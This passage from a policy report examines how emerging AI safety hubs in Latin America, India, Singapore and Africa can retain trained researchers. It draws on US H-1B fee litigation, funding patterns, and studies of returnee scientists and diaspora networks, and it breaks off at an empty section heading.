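In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B visa, instead of the usual $2,000 to $5,000. The order exempted renewals and people already in the United States on student visas, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The fee therefore applies mainly to people American employers hire directly from abroad, such as a fellow in Cape Town or Bangalore. The Cape Town fellowship spends about the same amount on five fellows, and a small non-profit would rarely pay that much for one recruit. A fellow who first enrols in an American master's degree avoids the fee.

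Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. In December 2025 a federal court in Washington upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, according to the National Law Review. On 8 June 2026 Leo Sorokin, a judge in Boston, ruled in a case brought by 20 states that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). An appeals court refused on 24 July to suspend his ruling, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). Four days later the immigration service agreed to stop collecting the fee, according to *Federal Court Cases*, a running record kept by AILA, an association of American immigration lawyers. A judge in California later threw out the policies that agencies had used to apply the fee because the agencies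 had skipped the required procedure, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

As of the last reported rulings, in autumn 2026, employers therefore did not have to pay. But the administration has appealed the Boston ruling, and in September Trump extended the order for another year. The immigration authorities have also proposed the separate fee of $103,265 through ordinary rule-making, with public comments due by 24 September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). An organiser planning a 2027 cohort can't know whether either fee will apply to its fellows.

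Nobody appears to have measured whether the fee moved jobs to India or anywhere else. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) mentions a reported 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. That figure counts visa requests, so it doesn't show whether the firms hired the same people in India, hired Americans or hired nobody. Reuters reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the big users of the visa that are expanding in India, but links this to changes in how the US government screens and processes applicants as well as the fee.

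Glennon's results suggest that large technology firms would move some jobs if they treated the fee like a visa refusal. But the cap she studied was settled law, while this fee lasted less than a year before a court blocked it. A firm may be unwilling to open an office in Hyderabad in response to a rule that could disappear.

More Google jobs in India could also make it harder to keep people in AI safety. They would give a fellow a good reason to stay in Bangalore, but most would presumably be ordinary engineering jobs at salaries a local safety group couldn't match.

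### Training without employers in Latin America

Latin America has trained people in AI safety, but the employers to hire them have yet to appear. Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship have closed, but members of the Buenos Aires community have published research on whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning, and on having AI systems debate each other so that a human can judge their answers. They have also worked on making tests for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge more robust, and looked for weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence.

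Most of this research consists of weekend sprint projects and short workshop papers, some of them written with established researchers abroad. A weekend is long enough to test an idea but not to follow it up. The region's universities have strong groups in machine learning and language processing but no technical safety laboratory, so nobody is paid to develop a sprint project into a longer research programme.

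How funders spent their money helps explain this. Open Philanthropy, the main funder, has spent roughly $800,000 on building AI safety capacity in the region, by one Brazilian researcher's estimate. If that includes the $652,465 grant to Condor Camp, about four fifths of the money went to a programme that has since closed. The camps may still have been worthwhile, since their alumni can do useful work anywhere, but they didn't create a lasting employer in the region.

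Other funders have not filled the gap. The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund general AI research but have no budget line for safety. A regional development bank and Amazon's cloud business support LatamGPT, a Chilean-led language model intended to represent the region. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a major source of donations to effective altruism, organisers cancelled outreach across the region.

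No Latin American government runs a working AI safety institute, though Brazil said at the Paris AI summit in 2025 that it would create one with a focus on the environment. Two Brazilian policy institutes, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an advisory body designed for a country that uses advanced AI but doesn't develop the leading models. The proposed body has no legal mandate or budget.

A funder could start by paying for one or two safety researchers in an existing university group, which would create jobs sooner than founding an institute. The group at the Federal University of Goiás that built the MiJaBench test, for example, already has computing experts and students, and the university will still exist when a grant ends. But the professor's other projects would compete for the researchers' time, and a university may not keep them once the outside money runs out. A funder could ask the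 university to commit in writing to paying part of their salaries after, say, three years.

### What $104 a participant leaves out

The Bogotá site of Apart Research's June 2026 sprint is the clearest example of how much a hub can do without paid staff. Participants produced 11 reports over the weekend. The event cost about $3,430 for 33 people, or $104 per person and about $310 per report. Almost half of the money went to food, and $528 went to renting a house where participants from other cities also slept. Apart Research paid about $3,030, and the local group, AI Safety Colombia, paid the remaining $400.

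These figures exclude the prizes, judging and online platform, which Apart Research provided for all 17 sites. They also exclude the time of the organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon and began preparing six weeks beforehand. Paying the organiser $20 an hour for 120 hours, for example, would have raised the cost to about $177 a participant. That is still cheap, but a volunteer who can give up their evenings for one event may not be able to do so every two months.

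The organiser's work also continues after the event. The organiser has since held a reunion, met participants one by one and posted openings to a group chat every day. A local research group on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, is also under discussion. With a salary, the organiser would run sprints regularly and support the projects that come out of them. Six sprints a year at the same cost each would total about $20,600, so the salary would probably be the largest expense.

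That salary would fund one job running events, but no research jobs for the 25 people who finished a report. The organiser, whose model is Buenos Aires, hopes to build a local pipeline that reliably moves talented people into AI safety careers. Without research employers in Colombia, a more efficient pipeline would mostly move them abroad, so a funder who wants the work done locally would also have to pay for research posts.

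### Three possible anchor employers

Elsewhere, three kinds of institution could become the employer that Bogotá and Buenos Aires lack. The number of permanent research posts at each is the most important figure for trained people looking for work, but it is hard to establish.

| Institution | Type | Main attraction | Main risk for local jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's Singapore office | Branch of a foreign non-profit | Experienced researchers with an established programme | Head office can close it or move its best staff abroad |
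| IndiaAI Safety Institute | State body spread across existing institutions | Projects in universities that will outlast a grant | Small, scattered teams and short contracts |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Partnership with the University of Cape Town | Backing from two governments and a local university | The grant may end before posts become permanent |

FAR.AI, the Berkeley research non-profit, announced the Singapore office in July 2026. The office is its first abroad and is meant to be a long-term base for its work in Asia. An established organisation can bring a research agenda, methods and a reputation that a new local group would need years to build, and employers elsewhere will recognise its references. But FAR.AI can also transfer a good researcher from Singapore to Berkeley without advertising a job, so the office might keep some people in Asia while helping others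 leave.

Its value to other emerging hubs is also limited. Singapore is rich and recruits from the whole region. A Filipino who takes a job there has still left Manila, even if they live much nearer home than they would in London. Manila would gain a local employer only if FAR.AI let that person hire and supervise people in Manila.

India has chosen almost the opposite design. Its AI safety institute is a virtual network of cells at different institutions, each with its own mandate, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, also supports thirteen projects on safe and trusted AI. In one, the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur is developing a form of machine unlearning, which makes a model forget harmful or incorrect training data without retraining the model.

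This design can spread work well beyond Bangalore and Delhi, and it relies on professors who already have salaries. If each of the thirteen projects employed two or three junior researchers, that would create 26 to 39 jobs. But a project post usually ends with the project, and a team of three has no room for promotion. A young researcher in Jodhpur may have to leave to find their next job, even if India has plenty of safety projects.

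Britain's AI Security Institute hires on a much larger scale, with 215 postings on the 80,000 Hours job board over three years. A single employer of that size can train newcomers, promote them and replace those who leave. India could combine the two approaches by giving its institute a modest permanent staff and keeping the university projects around it. India's February 2026 summit would have been a natural place to announce this, but the Atlantic Council noted that the institute was not on the agenda a few months beforehand.

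Cape Town's hub is the closest example of what Latin America lacks. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, is setting it up with the University of Cape Town. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry fund it through a multi-year grant, according to the center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026). The project followed a paper on an African agenda for AI safety, which one of the center's senior researchers led.

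The center has a team of 13, who work on many subjects besides safety. If each stayed four years, it would have about three vacancies a year, mostly in policy, law and social science. Those jobs would suit a graduate of a governance fellowship, but not someone who has spent three months studying the inside of a neural network. More than 140 other researchers around the world collected evidence for the center's index of responsible AI, but that network is a better source of contacts than of long-term jobs. The university is more likely to offer technical jobs because it can employ lecturers and doctoral students, including the student who helped manage the Cape Town fellowship.

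Unlike the funders in Latin America, the hub's funders are two governments with no ties to effective altruism, so local institutions may be less wary of the hub, and a setback for one philanthropist would not close it. But both funders are still foreign, and aid budgets shrink too. The center has many partners for its other work, including the Gates Foundation, Google and Meta. Working with Google and Meta makes the center less dependent on donors but may make it harder to criticise those companies.

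### AI companies' offices in Bengaluru and Singapore

Leading AI companies have offices in both cities and could hire far more people than any of these institutions. Whether they count as anchor employers depends on how many of their jobs there are in safety research rather than sales, customer support or general engineering, which is hard to establish. A company can put salespeople near its customers and keep the people who test its most powerful models at headquarters. Glennon found that research-intensive jobs moved abroad most readily, which suggests that this division isn't fixed, but she studied multinationals in general, and AI companies may guard their strongest models more closely.

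An organiser can check an office by looking at its vacancies and asking who would manage a new safety researcher. If the manager is in San Francisco, the job resembles a remote post, and promotion may require a move. A safety team with its own leader in Bengaluru could take on fellows every year.

### Paying for posts as well as places

If a shortage of jobs limits retention, funders need to pay for jobs as well as training. At Cape Town's cost of about $20,500 a fellow, a cohort of ten costs $205,000. If a research post in an emerging hub costs $40,000 a year including overheads, the 20 posts needed to take in five people a year cost $800,000 a year, about four times as much as the training. The $40,000 is a guess, and senior people would cost more, but lasting jobs would be the larger expense at any plausible figure. This may be one reason funders have mostly paid for courses and camps.

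The same $205,000 would employ five people from the last cohort for a year. If a hub already has more trained people than jobs, this is probably a better use of the money than training another cohort, as long as the five have a university or organisation to work in and somebody to supervise them. Without a supervisor, they might learn little from the year.

A funder who cares only about reducing risk from AI might prefer to pay for a job in London. But giving policy advice in Nairobi and testing how an AI system fails in a Kenyan hospital are harder to do from London, so jobs doing this work are sensible ones to fund first.

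Jobs created with grants still depend on a few donors, and losing a donor does more harm to an employer than to a camp. Students miss a summer programme if a camp loses its funder, whereas the senior people leave if an employer does, and the hub can no longer train others. A grant that lasts four or five years, with a university or government paying a growing share, would protect these jobs better than one renewed annually. A second funder with different priorities would also help, even if it contributed less than the first.

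## Bringing people back: founders, recruitment schemes and return requirements

A hub that can pay for a senior research post still has to fill it, and the obvious candidates are people who left, trained abroad and might come home. Malaysia has tried to attract such people with a tax break and China with research money, while the United States requires some of the foreigners it trains to leave. But most of the enthusiasm for returnees comes from the history of the computer industry.

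### Engineers between California and Asia

AnnaLee Saxenian helped popularise the idea that emigrants can build industries at home. In *Brain Circulation* (2002), she argued that skilled immigration to Silicon Valley could benefit both the United States and the immigrants' home countries. More than a quarter of the Valley's highly skilled workers were immigrants, many of them from Taiwan, India and China. Some later moved home and others began working in both places, connecting California with chip makers in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and new technology companies in Bangalore and Shanghai.

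Besides their technical skill, these engineers took home experience and contacts. Someone who had spent ten years at a Californian chip company knew how to run a design team and what customers abroad would want, and could ring a former colleague to find a specialised part or arrange a meeting with an investor. Investors and officials at home often took founders with American careers more seriously. Saxenian called these people the new Argonauts, after the Greek sailors who went with Jason in search of the golden fleece.

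Taiwan benefited more from its returnees than India did, largely because its government created opportunities for them at home. Japan and Korea usually backed large, established companies. According to Saxenian, in *The Silicon Valley-Hsinchu Connection*, Taiwan instead offered incentives to whole sectors, and its research institute ITRI passed technology to local firms and encouraged investors to start new ones. The government also recruited engineers in the United States, asked for their advice and built a science park at Hsinchu.

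India had no comparable programme. *The Indian Returnee Paradox* (Wadhwa, Saxenian and colleagues, 2026) describes returnees there as scattered and left to deal with a slow bureaucracy on their own. Most founders of India's big software exporters, such as Infosys, Wipro and TCS, had spent little time abroad.

Kenney and colleagues found very few returnees among Taiwan's early founders too. Wadhwa and colleagues call this debatable, because returnees helped set up the institutions Taiwan's firms depended on. Both could be right, since an engineer who advised a ministry on a science park wouldn't appear in a list of founders.

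### Who is missing from the founders' stories

Saxenian's account is based largely on interviews and surveys. *The American Brain Drain and Asia* describes three years of research in which a team that included Saxenian and Vivek Wadhwa interviewed hundreds of company founders and surveyed more than 1,000 returnees. Saxenian had earlier surveyed immigrant professionals in Silicon Valley for PPIC, a Californian policy institute, and found that many did business with their home countries without moving back.

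Interviews can show how a founder used a contact in California, but not how often returnees manage to build anything. A returnee whose company failed and who then took a job in Dubai is hard to trace. A sample of founders leaves out returnees who took ordinary jobs, and it may also miss local founders who never left. In a survey from around 2011, 72% of Indian returnees said that opportunities to start a business were better in India than in the United States, but many Indians who disagreed had presumably stayed in the United States and so were not surveyed.

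Wadhwa and colleagues' 2026 study avoids some of these problems. It covers 596 Indian high-tech start-ups founded between 2016 and 2023, including those that closed. It counts a start-up as returnee-founded if at least one founder had spent a year or more abroad, so that group includes mixed teams of returnees and locals. The table leaves out 21 firms whose returnee founders had spent less than two years away.

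| | A founder spent two or more years abroad (180 firms) | No founder spent a year abroad (395 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Median funding raised | $441,000 | $113,000 |
| Average funding raised | $4.1 million | $5.0 million |
| Median yearly revenue | $93,000 | $44,000 |
| Closed by late 2023 | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Valued at $1 billion or more | 0 | 3 |

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that domestic founders now do better than returnees, but their figures support this only for the largest companies. A typical returnee firm raised more money, earned more and was less likely to close. The averages favour domestic founders because of a few very large companies, one with revenue of over $1 billion. These comparisons don't show the effect of going abroad, since people who can afford to study overseas may also find it easier to raise money.

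Returnees who joined a start-up after its launch were more often in firms that grew fast, which may be the more useful finding for an emerging AI safety hub. A hub with a small local group might get more from a returnee who joins it than from one who starts a rival organisation. The link between returnees and growth is also only a correlation, since growing firms can afford to hire people with foreign experience.

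### Local engineers under returnee managers

The evidence is better on what returnees do for the people around them. Prithwiraj Choudhury, who co-wrote the study of Indian exam scorers, examined 1,315 employees at the Indian research centre of a large multinational technology company. In most companies, ambitious graduates seek out the best managers and managers pick the best graduates, so a returnee's successful team is weak evidence that the returnee helped. At this centre, rigid personnel rules assigned new graduates to managers without regard to the graduates' observable characteristics.

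*Return migration and geography of innovation in MNEs* (Choudhury, 2016) found that graduates who worked under returnee managers filed disproportionately more US patents. It also found some evidence that these managers passed on knowledge from the company's headquarters to local staff.

The rules spread the graduates evenly but did not determine who became a returnee manager. Those managers may have been more able than their colleagues before they went abroad, so the study is stronger evidence for hiring such people than for sending more people abroad. They also worked in a company with a research budget, a patent department and a headquarters to learn from. A returnee who manages FAR.AI's Singapore office would have similar support, but one who joins a volunteer group in Bogotá would not.

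In another paper on 1,315 inventors at a multinational's Indian research centre, Choudhury found that people who made short trips to headquarters later filed more patents. Managers may have sent their most promising engineers, so the trips may not have caused the patents. Still, such visits may bring some of the benefit of return without anybody emigrating.

### Malaysia's tax break

From 2011, Malaysia offered skilled citizens working abroad a flat 15% income tax for five years if they came home, when its top rate was 25%. They could also buy two cars tax-free, and a foreign spouse and children received permanent residence. Applicants had to have worked abroad for the previous three years and have no obligation to return, so the government wasn't paying for returns that a scholarship contract already required.

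The agency that ran the scheme also looked for a minimum number of years of work abroad, from two for someone with a doctorate to ten for someone with a technical diploma. It did not publish the exact cut-offs and sometimes made exceptions. Among applicants who already had a job offer in Malaysia, those just past the cut-off had a 96% chance of approval, compared with less than 44% for those just short of it. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so *Global Migration of Talent and Tax Incentives* (Del Carpio, Ozden and colleagues, 2016) uses the gap in approval to estimate how much the tax break affected return.

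The agency kept no record of whether rejected applicants came home. The researchers phoned each of them up to three times, searched LinkedIn for those they couldn't reach, and traced 86% in total. The table shows the share of 2011 and 2012 applicants who returned.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Had a job offer in Malaysia | 93% | 76% |
| Had no job offer | 69% | 60% |

Most rejected applicants returned home without the tax break, so much of the benefit went to people who would have returned anyway. But the 17-point gap among people with job offers probably understates the scheme's effect. Applying took a lot of paperwork, so people with little chance of approval had most reason to apply if they could earn a high salary in Malaysia, and such people would often have returned without the scheme. When the researchers compared applicants on either side of the cut-off, they found that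 approval raised the chance of return by about 40 percentage points.

Del Carpio and colleagues found no effect distinguishable from zero for people without a job offer. By their account, someone with an offer could compare an exact salary and tax saving with their current job, and the agency usually decided within 30 days, while the offer was still open. They explain that people without an offer mostly applied because they wanted to live in Malaysia for other reasons, and lower tax had little influence on their decision.

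The scheme cost the government almost nothing. The government lost tax on people who would have come home anyway and gained tax from those who returned because of the scheme, and the net result was between a loss of $6,900 and a gain of $4,200 per applicant. The cost was this low because about three quarters of the returnees were among the top 1% of Malaysian earners. Italy's tax break for returnees had a similar effect on return, according to *Tax Incentives and Return Migration* (2026), but it pays for itself only if enough people stay after the benefit ends.

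The Malaysian estimates cover return and tax revenue, but not whether returnees made their colleagues or employers more productive, which was the scheme's main purpose.

### China's grants for young scientists

China's Young Thousand Talents scheme, which began in 2010, paid scientists under 40 who were working abroad to move home to full-time posts, and funded their research. Each received 500,000 yuan and a start-up grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan, according to Lem's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists*. At the exchange rates of the time, that was roughly $240,000 to $560,000, more than it costs to train a cohort of ten in Cape Town.

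Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the first four intakes of China's Young Thousand Talents programme in a 2023 paper in *Science*. They followed 339 scientists who accepted the award; another 73 turned it down, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Before they returned, the 339 ranked roughly between the top 10% and top 15% of scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. The scheme therefore attracted strong researchers but on the whole not the very best, who probably had the least to gain from moving.

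After returning to China, scientists recruited through the Young Thousand Talents programme published 27% more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad. The gap was 144% for papers on which they were the last author, the place usually reserved for the head of the research group, according to SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by a Stanford research centre. Much of the gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for the returnees' larger grants and teams. China had made young scientists heads of laboratories several years earlier than an American university might have. Emerging AI safety hubs are short of senior people, so they could let able researchers lead groups early, but only if they also paid for a team.

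It is unclear how many of the 339 would have come home without the award. The comparison with scientists who stayed abroad shows how returnees fared but doesn't explain why they returned. China was increasing its research spending in those years, and some winners would probably have moved for an ordinary professorship.

There is more evidence on what returnees did for other scientists. In a 2026 working paper, Shihang Ru and colleagues followed authors in elite journals from 2003 to 2022, when the number returning to China each year rose from 31 to 1,409. They looked at scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad and then wrote a first paper with a returnee. The quality of their work, measured by citations, rose by about 8% that year and by about 15% three years later, according to SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. These scientists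 already had foreign contacts, so the returnee must have brought something else, such as specialist skills or knowledge of how the top journals work.

One more returnee at a typical institution was also associated with a 17% rise in quality among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. That figure is less reliable because improving departments attract returnees, and the researchers could control only for how strong a department already was.

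The benefits also varied by subject. Returning chemists outperformed similar scientists who had stayed in the United States, but returning life scientists did worse than their counterparts who had stayed. Ru and colleagues suggest that some fields in China could make better use of returnees than others, though they did not test this.

### The Fulbright rule

The Fulbright programme pays for foreign students to take degrees in the United States, on condition that they then return home for at least two years. The rule is useful to researchers because it sends promising people home whether or not they have good prospects there.

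In *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, Kahn and MacGarvie matched 244 Fulbright scientists with 244 similar foreign scientists who had trained in America without a return requirement. After their doctorates, the Fulbright scientists spent more than twice the share of their time outside the United States. If the matched scientists show what the Fulbright group would otherwise have done, less than half of that time outside the country would have happened without the programme. But a discussant's comment on the published version, *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, noted that the award did not appear to be random, so the two groups may have differed in ability.

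The rule's effect on science depends on where the scientists go. In a later paper, *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, Kahn and MacGarvie (2016) used the return requirement to estimate how location affects research. Scientists whom the rule sent to countries with low incomes per person produced much less research than they would have in the United States, while those sent to rich countries produced about as much.

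A scientist's return can benefit the home country even when the scientist loses by it. Batista and colleagues report that researchers in returned Fulbright scientists' home countries cited them 90% more than they cited a control group. When an African scientist who had trained in the United States went home, colleagues who had never emigrated published 12% more. MacGarvie reports in slides that Fulbright scientists wrote fewer papers with American co-authors than other foreign graduates did, but more papers with authors in both the United States and the scientist's own country.

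As a rough calculation from those figures, if return halves a scientist's own output and raises each colleague's by 12%, the scientist would need more than four equally productive colleagues for the gains to make up for the loss. A university department in Nairobi may have that many, but an AI safety group of two or three people does not. Bringing the scientist home to such a group would then reduce the total amount of safety research, though a funder who wants a research community in Nairobi might still be satisfied.

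The loss might be smaller in AI safety than in chemistry, which depends more on laboratory equipment, and there may be none in policy work on the home country. But returnees doing technical work would still lack experienced colleagues nearby, and equipment grants cannot make up for that.

### AI safety founders and recent return to India

An AI safety group in an emerging hub can operate without a leader who has moved home permanently, as the ILINA Program has done while Cecil Abungu studies at Cambridge. One case isn't enough to tell how often returnees start such groups, or whether their groups last longer than others. A researcher could find out by listing every group founded since 2022, including those that have closed, and recording where each founder had trained and worked, much as Wadhwa and colleagues did for Indian start-ups.

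India might be the most likely place to find returnees, because American visas have become harder to get and technology companies are expanding there. A company's announcement that it is hiring in Hyderabad does not show that anyone has moved back, however, since the new staff may never have left. To measure return, researchers have to track where the same people live over time.

*Greener pastures* (2024) used 7,177 career histories from LinkedIn and found that about a third of Indian-born graduates of American universities had left the United States. Some may have gone to other countries, so fewer than a third may have returned to India. The study appeared a year before President Trump introduced the $100,000 H-1B fee, so it doesn't reflect any effect of the fee.

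The start-up data do not suggest that more founders are returning either. In 2017, 60 of the new firms in Wadhwa and colleagues' sample had a founder who had spent at least two years abroad, compared with 93 whose founders had spent less than a year abroad. In 2020 the numbers were 25 and 76. The pandemic may explain some of the change, and these counts miss most returnees, who never start a company.

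More recent research covers why people return but not how many do. In *Why stay, why return*, Varma (2026) studied Indian scientists and engineers who had worked in American information technology and biotechnology companies. Those who returned mentioned family, career opportunities, plans to start a business, trouble with American immigration rules and an attachment to Indian culture. Those who stayed in America mentioned better career prospects. An organiser in Bangalore can help with career opportunities but cannot influence most of the other reasons.

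### A return grant, an obligation or a job

Suppose a fellowship offered a cash grant to any alumnus who moved home from abroad. Some would have moved anyway, and the funder would have to pay them too. If a share r₁ returns with the grant and a share r₀ would have returned without it, the number of grants the funder pays for each additional returnee is

r₁ / (r₁ − r₀).

In the Malaysian scheme, 93% of people with job offers returned, and the estimated effect on their return rate was 40 percentage points. These figures imply about 2.3 grants for each person who returned because of the scheme. At $10,000 per grant, each additional returnee would cost about $23,000. Malaysia could recover its costs through returnees' taxes, which a charity cannot do. For people without a job offer, the effect was close to zero, so the cost per additional returnee could be extremely high.

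Most AI safety alumni abroad would be in this second position, because few employers at home could make them an offer. Ordinary employers may also be reluctant to hire them. *Do Employers Value Return Migrants?* reports an experiment in the Philippines in which applications that mentioned work abroad received 12% fewer callbacks than otherwise identical ones. The callback rate seemed to fall as time abroad lengthened.

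A return grant on its own is therefore a poor use of a small fellowship's money. China's approach of paying for a post and a team is more promising, though far more expensive. If a research post costs $40,000 a year, which is a guess, employing one returnee and one junior colleague for three years would cost $240,000, excluding computing costs. That makes sense for a funder who already plans to create jobs in the city. The funder should also advertise the senior post to local people, since someone who never left may be just as good and won't need to be persuaded to move.

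An obligation to return would be even less useful. For someone who lives and trains in Manila, it would amount to a ban on leaving. The American government can enforce the Fulbright rule because it controls visas, whereas a charity could only ask for its money back. A Cape Town fellow receives a stipend of about $9,000 over three months. The Indian programmers Clemens studied earned about $58,000 more a year by working abroad, so a fellow with a similar gain could repay the stipend with less than two months of the extra earnings. A penalty large enough to keep people at home would deter applicants without savings and punish those who left because they couldn't find work.

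The country that provides the training may object too. The Institute for Progress (2024), an American think tank, complains that return requirements force out young scientists whose training the United States has paid for.

Organisers who want people to gain experience abroad and come back would do better to choose mid-career people who already have a job at home. A university in Cape Town or a regulator in Nairobi could release an employee to an established centre for two or three months and keep the post open. According to Columbia Business School's *Reversing Brain Drain*, companies that send staff abroad intending them to come back are good at capturing what they learn. Choudhury's finding on short trips to headquarters is also encouraging. The employee could still resign and stay abroad, but they would be giving up a job rather than breaking a promise to a charity. The fellowship would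 have to cover their salary while they were away, but would not need to create a post for them afterwards.

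## Drawing on people who stay abroad

Most fellows who settle abroad will probably stay there, and paying them to return is expensive. But a researcher in London can recommend a former classmate for a job, explain a new method on a call or hire an assistant in Nairobi. Saxenian surveyed immigrant professionals in Silicon Valley about this kind of help. *Diasporas and Domestic Entrepreneurs* (Nanda and Khanna, 2008) cites the results for Indians: 80% had exchanged information about American jobs or business with people in India, 67% had advised people there or helped arrange contracts, and 18% had invested their own money in Indian start-ups or venture funds.

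These answers show that many emigrants keep in touch, but not whether the contact changes anything at home. Economists have looked for such changes in patents, company surveys and records of freelance work.

### Patents as a record of who learns from whom

A patent cites the earlier patents that it builds on, so citations roughly show who learned from whom. William Kerr, a Harvard economist, used them to study ties between researchers in the United States and their countries of origin. He describes his method in *U.S. Ethnic Scientists and Entrepreneurs* (2007), a summary published by the Cleveland Fed. He ran the 4.3 million inventor names on American patents from 1975 to 1999 through a database that marketing companies use to guess ethnicity. An inventor called Yu is probably Chinese, and one called Banerjee is probably Indian. The database labelled 99% of the inventors who applied from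 Japan as Japanese, so the guesses seem good. But a surname doesn't show whether an engineer immigrated or was born in the United States, so Kerr measured ethnic communities rather than emigrants.

Inventors abroad cited American inventors of their own ethnicity more often than they cited other American inventors in the same technical field. The gap was largest just after an invention appeared. Kerr attributes the difference to personal contacts, which make people aware of new technology sooner and help them understand what a patent doesn't explain.

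Kerr (2008), in *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, estimated that a 10% stronger connection to American research through these communities raises a country's manufacturing output by 1 to 3%. Causation could also run the other way, since a booming economy may send more engineers to America. Kerr therefore also used changes in American immigration quotas, which let in more scientists from some countries for reasons unrelated to how those countries' factories were doing.

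AI safety differs in two ways. First, researchers post most of their results online, so early news of a discovery is worth less. An emigrant is more useful for passing on what never gets published, such as which experiments failed or what a particular team is looking for in a new hire. Second, the countries Kerr studied had manufacturers ready to use the technology, while a hub with hardly any AI safety employers has few people who could act on what an emigrant tells them.

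### Emigrants compared with colleagues at home

Kerr's estimates show what emigrants contribute, but emigrants would also have shared knowledge with colleagues if they had stayed. Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, compared these two contributions for India. They started from 831 American patents whose inventors all lived in India. For each earlier patent that these cited, they looked for a control patent from the same year and technical class. If neither location nor origin mattered, inventors in India and Indian emigrants would appear as often on the control patents as on the cited ones.

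A patent by someone else in India was 81% more likely to be a real citation than one by an unconnected foreigner, and a patent by an Indian emigrant was 14% more likely.

The researchers used a simple model to work out what this means for India as a whole. Set the chance of learning something from an unconnected foreign inventor at 1, from an inventor at home at 1 + h, and from an emigrant at 1 + d. Suppose there are N Indian inventors and Z foreign ones, and one Indian leaves. India loses everything that person would have learned at home, which is about Z + N(1 + h). Each of the roughly N people who remain has one more contact abroad and one fewer at home, a total change of N(d − h). If N is large, India's inventors therefore learn more overall only when

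d > 1 + 2h + Z / N.

With h at 0.81, d would have to exceed 2.6 even if there were no foreign inventors, but the estimate for d was 0.14. Even the inventors who remain would benefit only if d were greater than h.

The emigrants were also unusually good inventors. Patents by people who later left India received about 18 citations on average, compared with just over two for everyone else's, although the first group had only 22 patents.

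The exception is India's most important inventions. Among the 7% or so of patents that later inventors cited most, the advantage of emigrants over unconnected foreigners rose to about 100%, and the advantage of people at home was no longer statistically significant. A few patents account for most of the value of inventions, so emigrants may matter more than the average suggests. But this result comes from only 59 patents. Every emigrant patent in that comparison was a real citation rather than a control, which probably means there were very few of them. And a d of about 1 would satisfy the condition only if h were zero and foreign inventors were scarce. Agrawal and colleagues say only that the exception makes them hesitate to conclude that emigration never helps.

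The researchers also found that, in computing and communications, inventors in India had no detectable advantage over foreigners as a source of knowledge. A technical AI safety researcher in Bangalore may therefore lose less when a colleague leaves than a chemist would, though the sample for this field was small too. Indian inventors at multinational companies were especially likely to cite emigrants who worked for the same company elsewhere. Once the researchers controlled for this, emigrants' remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant. A shared employer may explain much of the benefit that people attribute to shared nationality, which is an argument for branch offices over alumni lists.

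Citations are a crude measure of learning. In a survey the researchers cite, inventors reported in about half their responses that no knowledge had passed between them and the people who cited them. Studies of what countries go on to invent are more encouraging. Batista and colleagues estimate that when changes in European mobility laws led to 1% more emigration, patent applications in the countries people left rose by 0.64% over the next two years. Europeans can travel home cheaply and have well-funded laboratories to work with there, so I would not expect the same rise in Nairobi.

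### Founders outside the main software cities

Someone trying to sell software from a small Indian city has trouble winning an American client's trust, because software is hard to specify fully in advance and contracts are hard to enforce in another country. An Indian manager in California who knows both sides can vouch for the seller.

In 2004, Nanda and Khanna surveyed the chief executives of Indian software companies and got 207 usable replies. They asked each to name up to five people outside the firm whom they had recently consulted about business. Outside the main software cities, 36% had an Indian emigrant among these contacts, compared with 23% in the main cities. Chief executives who had lived abroad for at least a year relied on emigrants most, but only outside the main cities. Their companies outside the main cities also had higher revenue than those run by local people who had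 never lived abroad, by a wider margin than in the main cities.

This seems to be because emigrants make up for what a city lacks. Entrepreneurs in Bangalore said that people "just swing by", and the industry association held many of its conferences in the main cities. Founders elsewhere had to find clients and investors some other way. Those in places with fewer bank branches also relied more on money from abroad.

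The survey reached only companies that had survived, and small-city companies without foreign contacts may have closed more often. Revenue figures were available for just 111 companies. When the researchers tried to correct for founders' choices about where to live, the estimates grew but became too imprecise to be statistically significant. The summary of the final version, Nanda and Khanna (2010), covers who relied on emigrants for leads and finance but leaves out the revenue finding, which is less certain.

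Emerging AI safety hubs are more like the small cities than like Bangalore. An emigrant's introduction probably helps more in Bogotá, which has no AI safety employer, than in Singapore, where FAR.AI now has an office. People in a hub may need such introductions less as it grows.

But the people who benefited most already had foreign contacts. Some small-city founders told Nanda and Khanna that they struggled to get emigrants to help them at all. A student in Bogotá who has never left Colombia would be in the same position, and an informal alumni network would mostly help people who had already been on a fellowship abroad. An organiser can correct for this by making introductions, for example by asking each alumnus in London to speak each month to two students in Bogotá they have never met.

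### Emigrants as employers

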